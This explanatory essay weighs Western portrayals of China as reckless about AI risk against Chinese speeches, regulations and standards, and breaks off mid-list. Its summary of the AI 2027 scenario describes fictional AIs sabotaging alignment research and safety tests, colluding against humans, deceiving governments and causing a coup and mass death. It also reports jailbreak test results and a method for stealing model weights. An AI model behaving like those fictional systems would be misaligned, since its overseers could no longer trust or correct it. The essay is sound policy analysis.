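# Is China reckless about AI risk? Western portrayals set against the Chinese record

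## Who speaks for China on AI, and how much does a statement prove?

China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and Western writing about that competition often portrays China as reckless. In this portrayal, its leaders either do not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe or would race on regardless, its companies neglect safety, and its official statements on AI risk are empty. One can check this against a large Chinese record, which includes speeches by Xi Jinping (who heads both the Communist Party and the state), Party decisions, regulations, technical standards, company pledges, research papers and military writing. These come from bodies of very unequal power, so the same sentence can matter a great deal in one document and hardly at all in another. The word central to most of them, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security".

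### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, for example from AI-assisted weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and modify it. The developer cannot recall the model once people have copied it. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce answers its developer trained it to refuse.

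Scientists everywhere disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that researchers disagree about whether and when powerful AI could threaten humanity, and that some policy specialists consider the whole topic a distraction from present harms. A Chinese official who doubts that AI will escape control is therefore not reckless for that reason alone, since some Western scientists share his doubt.

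### Anquan: safety or security

English speakers use "safety" for protection against accidents and general harm, and "security" for protection against an adversary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全).

The ambiguity matters most in a phrase that senior Party leaders have used for years, that AI must be "*anquan*, reliable and controllable". If *anquan* means "safe", the leaders are asking for AI systems that don't malfunction and that people can stop. If it means "secure", they may be asking for China to own and control the technology, so that no foreign government or supplier can tamper with it or cut it off. Sheehan concluded from the context that the leaders had long meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

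Later uses of the phrase are harder to classify. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used it in an essay that the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised. In one paragraph he complained that advanced nations were trying to block latecomers and warned of growing technological risks, so either translation fits. In October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that paired the phrase with systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. That sounds closer to accident prevention, although the guidelines also aim for breakthroughs in core technologies.

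*Anquan* also covers political content. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs), describes FlagEval, a testing platform run by the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its "safety and values" category tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the state's idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". When a Chinese company reports that its model has passed an *anquan* test, a reader still has to find out what the test measured.

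Sometimes the position of a passage shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, adopted a decision with a clause on AI *anquan*. The Party's own English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence"; Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The clause is in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, and the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan infers that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. He could not tell which threats, because the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but not the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. Where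 the context is unclear, he and other translators write "safety/security".

### The bodies and their rank

The Politburo, its smaller Standing Committee, and above all Xi play the central role in high-level decisions, as Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* explains. The Politburo sits at the top of the Party's Central Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government beneath the Party, and a 2018 restructuring moved a good deal of its authority to the Party, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

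Below them, several ministries and agencies each hold a piece of AI policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on talks between China and the United States, divides the work roughly as follows:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and data. Companies need its review before they offer generative AI to the public, so if China blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would probably make that decision. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.
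- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. It also houses the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that tests AI models.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds and steers research, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and infrastructure.
- The Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence and threats to the state, and the Ministry of Public Security with policing and network security. State security officials do speak publicly on AI: in September 2026 Chen Yixin urged the swift creation of a risk-control system, as reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).
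- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in talks abroad.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces, answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which writes its own regulations for the military. Civilian AI rules are therefore weak evidence of military practice.

Foreigners mostly hear from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which has little power at home. According to the Asia Society briefing, it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the industry ministry or the PLA. A diplomat's promise changes what those bodies do only if the leadership above them wants it to. The briefing also finds that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority across the relevant fields. It finds much the same gap in Washington, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but cannot stop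 a release.

Outside government, professors have more influence than company executives. Sheehan observes that academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese business leaders are less willing than their American peers to argue publicly about policy and have less standing to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three of the most influential academics: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The leadership has probably heard their warnings, but that does not mean it agrees with them.

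A demand can also gain authority over time. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms that included a demand for AI to always stay under human control. In Sheehan's judgement, this was then soft guidance from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's opinion. Two years later Xi put nearly the same words into an initiative of his own, which gave the demand the top leadership's endorsement but did not make it a legal duty.

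### Which documents bind

The table runs from the weightiest kind of document to the lightest.

| Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision or guideline | Central Committee, sometimes jointly with the State Council | Steers the whole bureaucracy; sets few direct duties for companies |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; outranks all regulations and rules |
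| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; outranks ministry rules |
| Ministry rule | A ministry, or an agency such as the CAC | Binding within the issuer's field |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding technical requirement |
| Recommended (voluntary) standard | Standardisation authorities and ministries | Voluntary, with one exception described below |
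| Framework | Expert or standards committee | Guidance |
| Think-tank report | For example CAICT | None |

Party documents have great political weight but no place in China's formal ranking of laws. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) credits with "semi-constitutional status", sets that ranking, from the Constitution through laws and administrative regulations to rules. Officials use Party documents to decide what to legislate, fund and punish. The October 2026 guidelines, which are typical, contain 19 measures on technology and industry. As VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains, they set a direction and leave agencies to work out standards, enforcement and the responsibilities of companies. Companies have no new detailed duties until the agencies act.

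China has no comprehensive AI law, and its binding AI requirements are largely administrative rules. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. Under Article 102, the rules of different ministries have equal authority, so the CAC cannot overrule the industry ministry by issuing a rule. If their rules conflict, the State Council decides, and it can also annul a rule it considers inappropriate.

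A standard's legal force depends mainly on whether it is mandatory. Article 25 of the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) bars anyone from making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The state only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended ones. But a company that publicly announces that it follows a standard must meet it, and bears civil liability if its products fall short.

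Frameworks rank lower still. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the voluntary risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster.

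Material in early guidance can also be left out of later, more authoritative documents. TC260's technical guidance of February 2024 on testing generative AI encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, without prescribing tests for them. When the committee began to turn that guidance into a national standard, the first draft omitted the passage, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Anyone who cited only the guidance would have overstated China's commitment. Think-tank reports, such as the CAICT study that the newsletter ChinAI translated as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, show what advisers worry about, but they are not binding.

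### Cheap and costly signals

A signal is stronger evidence of sincerity when sending it means giving something up, because otherwise someone who did not mean it could send it just as easily.

An observer thinks an imaginary Chinese AI company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Its chief executive then gives a speech promising to put safety first. If nine in ten careful companies would give that speech, and eight in ten careless ones, since it is easy to give and pleases regulators, the observer should raise the chance that the company is careful from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. In another case, there is no speech, but the company's testers find that a new model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the company delays the launch for three months while customers leave for a rival. If four in ten careful companies would do this, and only one in twenty careless ones,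 the chance rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that how much an action reveals depends on how differently careful and careless companies would behave. That difference tends to be larger when the action is costly. Even a costly action is not proof, because a company might delay a launch over a software fault or a shortage of chips and call it caution.

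A government's signature can also be weak evidence of concern about AI risk. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, but the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Sheehan notes that Beijing also feared being excluded from international rule-making, which gave it another reason to sign. The same caution applies to Washington. VOA reports that in September 2026 six American companies signed a White House safety pact that specifies no penalties for breaking it.

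A statement's intended audience helps show how much it proves. Sheehan and Singer asked whether the second version of the TC260 framework was meant for foreigners or for Chinese officials and developers. An official English translation suggested a foreign audience, but the framework was released during a domestic cybersecurity week and its earlier version had led to Chinese standards, so they judged the domestic purpose stronger. That makes it more likely that the text reflects real thinking. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that scientists' speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no foreign publicity, would mainly affect opinion inside China even if they were staged as propaganda.

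When the evidence on Chinese attitudes conflicts, what companies and agencies did therefore counts for most, what the state required comes next, and what people said counts for least. A rule shows that the government will accept some burden on its industry, but only if it enforces the rule. Conduct is also the hardest to observe. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in remarks that VOA carried, that AI incidents in China may go unreported. A lack of known accidents is therefore poor evidence of care, and a lack of published safety tests does not prove that nobody ran any.

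## How do Western scenarios depict Chinese attitudes to AI risk?

The portrayal of China as reckless combines four claims that need separate names, because evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the others:

- The disbelief claim: Chinese leaders do not take catastrophic AI risk seriously.
- The racing claim: Chinese leaders may see the risk but would race on anyway, because they are behind or distrust the United States.
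- The careless-developer claim: Chinese AI companies build and release models with too little attention to safety.
- The empty-statement claim: Chinese safety statements are propaganda or diplomacy and change nothing in practice.

*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario, relies mostly on the racing claim but contradicts the disbelief claim, because its Chinese leader ends up more frightened of AI than the American president is.

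### The Chinese storyline in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional scenario month by month from mid-2025. By the end of 2027, AI has reached superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose successive systems are called Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its Chinese rival is the fictional DeepCent, a stand-in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

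China starts as a reluctant competitor. The unnamed General Secretary (Xi's Party title) prefers factories to software companies, which he distrusts. By mid-2026, American limits on chip exports and a lack of state support have left China with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he commits to the national push he had tried to avoid. The state begins to merge Chinese AI research into one collective led by DeepCent and builds it a giant data centre beside a nuclear power plant. In this part of the story, nobody in Beijing or Washington discusses whether AI might escape control.

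Chinese intelligence plans to steal the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's best model. The planners expect only one chance, so they must choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a stronger model. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2. OpenBrain detects the theft, and the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

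In AI 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI compute by August 2027, against 70% for all American companies together. AI does most of the research on both sides, speeding up American progress by a factor of 25 and Chinese progress by a factor of 10. In Beijing, even the doves propose stealing American AI again, while the hawks urge action against Taiwan, where a single company makes most of America's AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms-control treaty, without success. AI 2027 attributes this approach to China's fear of losing. The White House has asked a small group to plan for an AI that goes rogue, but considers that unlikely, and officials would rather widen the American lead than negotiate.

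### What each ending gives the Chinese leadership

The story splits in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that it is sabotaging the research that could expose this. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. Those who want to argue that DeepCent is only two months behind.

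In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. A month later, China is desperate for a slowdown that both sides would accept. The General Secretary wants one because he understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and because Chinese safety researchers' case about misalignment has left him "genuinely scared". He offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and the president agrees with them.

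China's system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. Early in 2028 it recognises what the American system is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each side's AI then persuades its military that the other country is building terrible weapons. In 2029 the governments make peace by replacing both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted goals of both. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

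In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds its systems so that people can read their reasoning, and loses its lead as a result. Washington then gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI compute. China fears that it will never catch up, wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. In the end neither government acts, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technical means of checking the other.

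The story comes closest to depicting China as reckless at this point. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same flaw, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Party leadership also knows about the danger, but because China is behind, it "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders the company to adopt a safety method that is supposed to reduce performance only slightly. DeepCent has less expertise in the problem than OpenBrain had in August, and the science is so unsettled that some expert will vouch for almost any method.

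By June 2028 Chinese leaders trust DeepCent-2, which has given them much persuasive evidence of its good behaviour. American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer to prove this if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they do run tests designed by the American system. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged them. It then secretly betrays China to the American system in return for a share of space resources. The two AIs also draw up a decoy peace treaty. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing that this is the whole deal, while the American system gives the White House an accurate account. Around 2030 DeepCent-2 helps a bloodless coup topple the Party.

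American leaders make the same mistake in the race ending. The company's management is "all-too-easily convinced" that a few quick fixes have dealt with the danger, and officials come to rely on a system that deceives them. The main difference is in the slowdown ending, where the Americans stop in time and the Chinese don't. Even there, the story attributes the Chinese choice to scarce compute and expertise, and nothing in it suggests that Chinese leaders care less about survival.

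Co-author Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has China wake up, steal the leading model, stay nearly level with America and enter an arms race. Someone who knew only this summary would expect a more aggressive China than the full scenario depicts.

### What the rivalry does for the plot

The theft keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain. Without it, China's shortage of chips would have let OpenBrain pull far ahead, and America could have paused for safety with little loss. The bargain in each ending also requires a second AI, which DeepCent supplies.

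AI 2027 says it was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, not by working backwards from an ending. The race ending was written first, and the slowdown ending was then added to show how humans might stay in control from roughly the same starting point. AI 2027 recommends neither ending as a plan, although it considers slowing down the better choice at the point where they diverge. It also warns that everything after 2026 is much more speculative.

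AI 2027 argues for some parts of its scenario in far more detail than others. It estimates the size of the stolen model weights file and describes how an insider's credentials could let attackers copy it in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. Its references on China concern chips, espionage and Chinese models. It cites no Chinese speech, rule or research paper on AI risk, so it infers the General Secretary's state of mind from China's position in second place.

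That inference would apply to any runner-up. In July 2027, the American companies trailing OpenBrain also call for immediate regulation to slow it down once they realise they are losing. *AI 2027* therefore gives a plausible account of how being behind affects a government's choices, but very little evidence about how China's actual leaders see AI.

### How Chinese-language media received the scenario

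*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a qualitative study, found that Chinese readers could open the *AI 2027* website without a VPN, software for getting around the state's internet blocks. The study calls this curious because the scenario includes a democratic revolution, a coup against the Party and a Chinese AI that betrays it. Chinese-language reports on the scenario omitted such material.

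Some commentators treated the scenario as a serious forecast and engaged with its worries about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and about rivalry between the two countries. Others called it alarmist or read it as a science-fiction thought experiment. Many posts had minimal views, likes or comments, so few people seem to have noticed the discussion. Several articles said the 71-page report had 76 pages, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

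This is thin evidence about the leadership, but it does show that a story about misaligned superintelligence could circulate in Chinese and be seriously discussed, provided it left out the Party's downfall. The open website is weaker evidence, since censors may have tolerated or overlooked an obscure foreign page.

### Anthropic's scenarios and the case for export controls

*2028*, a policy paper that the American AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, describes two possible worlds in order to recommend one of them. In the good one, Washington has tightened its controls on chip exports, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. In the bad one, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread around the world.

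The main danger in the paper is that the Party would use AI competently, to automate repression, strengthen the PLA and give state hackers better tools. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the paper argues, the Party would have had first access to it. This danger exists even if Chinese leaders are careful and keep their systems under control. Loss of control, the central danger in *AI 2027*, plays almost no part in the argument.

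Carelessness comes in as a supporting point. Anthropic grants that a growing number of researchers in China's AI companies and policy circles worry about safety, but argues that their concern has not produced practices on a par with those in the United States. It gives several pieces of evidence:

- As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. None had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
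- CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, which complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The figure for American reference models was 8%.
- An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models.
- Chinese developers often release capable models with open weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards.

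These findings concern misuse and publication, so they are relevant to the claim that developers are careless, but they can't show what Xi believes. The point about open weights is also weaker than it looks because, according to the same paper, Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, and it accuses Chinese developers of distillation attacks, in which they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the first two come from outside the company or concern public documents, but it is a reason to check whether Anthropic applies the same standard to American firms in the paper. It does so on one point, arguing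 that a close race would press companies in both countries to release models before taking prudent precautions and would make both governments reluctant to regulate.

Anthropic and *AI 2027* imply opposite conclusions about the benefits of an American lead. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead, because the lead would give America influence. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the prospect of an unbeatable American lead drives Beijing to consider war and to accept a doubtful safety method. Anthropic could reply that a developer short of chips builds weaker systems, which do less harm if they fail. Which effect is larger depends on how Chinese companies behave when the gap widens, and neither text offers evidence on that.

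The paper also allows a partial check on *AI 2027*, which forecast that the Chinese state would merge its AI companies from mid-2026. In May 2026 Anthropic still described separate competitors, and it cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The forecast of a six-month American lead was closer to Anthropic's estimate of several months or more.

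Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for export controls well before DeepSeek came close to the best American models in some respects, and at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that this made the controls even more important, although he thought many people greatly overstated the company's threat to American leadership. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer for over a year. But now, he said, one Chinese company belonged with the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier. Neither argument depends on a view about Chinese attitudes to risk. If a rival government is dangerous because of what it would do with powerful AI, its caution in building the technology is secondary.

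### Would China stop if America did?

Arguments against a pause rely most on the claim that China would race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of it in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which predicted an all-out Chinese effort once the Party understood the stakes. He expected both governments to take the safety risk seriously eventually, but argued that by then both would see that falling months behind could be permanent. He also argued that a treaty between close rivals would be unstable, and that a comfortable American lead would leave time to solve the safety problems.

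Amodei has similarly argued that if companies in every democratic country stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

That second reason is a factual claim, and Kokotajlo and colleagues are more hopeful about it. Their appendix describes how the two countries could check on each other. The simplest method is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. This would be very costly, and each side would suspect the other of hiding some chips, but a hidden data centre with 5% of the former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. A less drastic method is to put tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report what they are computing, with each country helping to design and install the devices in the other. They see a lack of political will as the main obstacle.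 But their hopes for the devices rest partly on the judgement of the fictional AIs in the story, which is a weak basis for a real treaty.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written ahead of a planned visit by Xi to the United States in September, proposes a deal with China to cap how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. It argues that the next step in the race, AI that improves its own successors, depends so heavily on new capacity that even a rough cap would delay it considerably. Such a cap might also be easier to check than a more precise limit, because large data centres are hard to hide, as the officials in *AI 2027* recognise.

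If Anthropic's figures are right, China would have a selfish reason to sign an agreement capping new computing capacity. The paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If the gap is growing that fast, a cap would hold back the United States more than China, so Beijing might agree even if it had no fear of AI. Washington would have to judge whether the delay was worth giving up some of its advantage.

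### Testing the four claims

Of the four claims, the one about disbelief has the least support in these texts. In *AI 2027* the General Secretary's early reluctance comes from his preference for manufacturing, and he later takes the warnings of Chinese researchers seriously. Anthropic reports growing concern among Chinese researchers but makes no claim about what China's leaders think.

The claim that China's statements about AI safety are empty hardly appears either. Anthropic does suspect Chinese officials and state media of calling export controls futile in order to influence American policymakers, but those statements are about chips, not safety. In *AI 2027*, it is the Chinese who dismiss an American safety warning as a ruse.

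The texts rely much more on the racing claim and the careless-developer claim than on the other two. The table shows what kind of evidence from China would support or weaken each of the four claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Leaders dismiss the danger when they address their own officials | Leaders warn officials at home, then pay for monitoring and emergency plans |
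| Racing | China refuses limits that would bind both countries and that both could verify | China accepts limits or inspections that slow its own developers, and keeps to them after it catches up |
| Careless developer | Chinese companies test less than American companies do with models of similar ability | Companies test for dangerous abilities and delay releases because of the results |
| Empty statement | Years pass without a rule, a budget or a penalty | Regulators turn the statement into duties and enforce them against Chinese companies |

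A Chinese offer to pause is ambiguous evidence of concern about AI, because a country that is losing a race gains from a pause whether or not it fears the technology. In *AI 2027* the General Secretary has both motives, and the Americans could not have told from the offer alone which mattered more to him. His willingness to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would have been better evidence. A refusal is also ambiguous, since a leader who fears AI might still reject a treaty that he expects the other side to break.

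Whether Chinese leaders doubt the danger or race despite accepting it also affects what other governments should do. If they doubt it, better evidence, such as a convincing demonstration of an AI that deceives its developers, might change their policy. If they accept it and race out of distrust, more evidence will achieve little, and they will need assurance that the Americans have stopped too.

Companies can be careless even when leaders are truly concerned, in China as in the United States. Any comparison should use models of similar ability and the same tests, because a less capable model can be easy to jailbreak and still do less harm. The same evidence can also be used to argue that Washington is reckless. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American president refuses a pause that his rival has asked for, and his officials keep using a system despite their own researchers' warnings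 about it.

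## What have China's top leaders said about the dangers of AI?

Xi Jinping endorsed a demand for human control of AI in 2023, and in July 2026 he publicly called for measures against a "loss of control". Chinese leaders also worry about misuse by criminals, content that threatens the Party's rule, and dependence on foreign technology. Of these concerns, only loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse are catastrophic risks. A leader can therefore talk a great deal about AI *anquan* (safety or security) without contradicting the claim that China's leaders don't believe in catastrophic AI risk.

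### Human control, 2023

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was clearly talking about loss of control. His words appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI. MIRI picked statements that suggest China would cooperate. Zhang was also a diplomat speaking abroad, so the quotation is weak evidence of policy at home.

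Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October 2023 and adopted the science ministry's demand for permanent human control. It also supports talks at the UN about an international body to govern AI, and encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks. The demand for human control could reflect a fear of runaway systems, but the passages MIRI selected don't mention any particular danger. Xi was addressing other governments, and he had reason to want China to help write international rules whether or not he feared runaway systems.

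### One line from the Third Plenum

Readers have drawn very different conclusions from the clause on supervising AI *anquan* in the Third Plenum decision of July 2024.

The clause appears in the decision's chapter on national security, alongside natural disasters, cybersecurity and biological security, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. Concordia AI, which promotes AI safety in China, regards the clause as the year's most important political meeting making AI safety a national priority. The decision is also long, with 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*.

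On a strong reading, the Party recognised AI as a possible source of disasters. The neighbouring items, epidemics and earthquakes, support this reading because they kill people on a large scale. So does Sheehan's point that the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. China Media Project (2024) concluded that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", and noted that both Politburo members and scientists had recently acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity. While the Central Committee was still meeting, the state news agency Xinhua published an article on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape control.

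Some Chinese security specialists read the clause this way. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an essay from a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities. The essay expected AI safety to be a key area of work for five years because the decision had included it. It accepted that scientific innovation could trigger catastrophes, and it wanted to stop people from using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it did not explicitly discuss loss of control, and one of the dangers it listed was that China might develop AI more slowly than other countries.

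The clause can be read as a promise of ordinary regulation. Bloomberg (2024) translated it as a plan for an "AI security supervision system", which sounds much less like disaster prevention. Three weeks after the plenum, Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, told Xinhua what the decision meant for his field. According to Concordia AI's summary in *AI Safety in China #17*, he discussed Chinese-made large models and computing capacity first, then applications, then *anquan* (safety or security). On *anquan*, he wanted standards for testing and emergency response, and the misuses he mentioned were leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property infringement.

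Some economists saw the clause as good for growth. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), of the Institute of Industrial Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called supervision a necessary response to AI's safety risks. They also described it as a first step toward removing institutional constraints and releasing new sources of growth.

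CSIS's *党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问* is a partial translation of the Party's question-and-answer study guide to the decision. Publishing houses under the Propaganda Department and the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers, compiled the guide to help officials understand the decision and carry it out. The official explainer that Sheehan consulted favours the weak reading, because it left out extreme risks.

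These readers mostly interpreted the clause in terms of their own institution's work. Zhuang runs an agency that polices content and data, the think tank works on national security, and Zhang and Li study industry. The clause's placement is still informative, but it doesn't show which accidents or attacks the drafters feared. Food and drug regulators, whose work the decision mentions just before, mostly deal with frequent, modest harms, while biosafety officials prepare for rare, very large ones.

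The clause therefore supports only the conclusion that in 2024 the leadership thought AI could harm the public seriously enough to need a standing system of supervision. It does not prove that the Party fears runaway AI, because the text expresses no such fear.

### Grey rhinos and emergency plans, early 2025

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He warned that if countries allowed "reckless competition" in AI to continue, they would see a "gray rhino", which in Chinese official language means a danger that is highly probable but neglected. He said he hoped AI would be an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box", and promised that China would not join in the recklessness.

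The expression has some weight. Concordia AI observes that top officials have rarely applied it to specific risks, and that concrete government action tended to accompany its use in finance. Ding also heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, so AI is part of his job. But the danger he named was competition between countries, and he at most implied a loss of control over AI. His complaint also suited a government that wanted the United States to relax its export controls. The speech is best read as a warning about international and economic security.

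He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver on a motorway cannot accelerate with confidence. The comparison assumes that the driver wants to go fast. Ding's point was that safety and development do not conflict, which leaves open what China would do if they did.

Two documents from the following month matter more than the speech, because they addressed officials at home. On 25 February the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, its first since 2005. The plan lists AI among the risks that officials must monitor, beside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. On 28 February Xi led a Politburo study session on building a safer China. The official account treats AI as a public security issue, along with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and says Xi wanted "preemptive prevention" in all of them.

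Neither text describes an AI emergency. The plan could cover a cyberattack, a failure in an automated power grid or a flood of false rumours. It may also cover threats to political stability, since Xi's idea of national security includes the security of the Party's rule. The two documents do show that the leadership included AI in its ordinary system for handling disasters, an administrative step with little value as foreign propaganda.

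### The Politburo hears about AI, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the report on it compulsory reading for staff and students that May. The report's title is mainly about economic and technological goals, calling for self-reliance, a focus on applications and the "healthy and orderly" development of AI. Outsiders normally see only summaries of such sessions, so the title does not reliably show everything the members discussed.

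Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo that day. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he argued three months later at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries and companies that rushed AI into use would gain a temporary advantage and weaken human oversight. Nobody outside the room knows whether he told the Politburo this, but the leadership had access to a specialist who held these views, so it would be hard to argue that the idea had never reached them.

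### Shanghai, July 2025

Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranked leader, opened the same conference on 26 July. He acknowledged that the risks of AI were attracting wide attention and argued that people should always control the technology. Seed Daily quotes him as saying that the balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society". The organisers did not publish his full remarks. The reported parts closely resemble his speech of the year before, and in them he presents human control as a general principle, without describing a specific scenario.

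The conference also produced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 proposals for international cooperation. Its safety measures are more practical than Li's speech:

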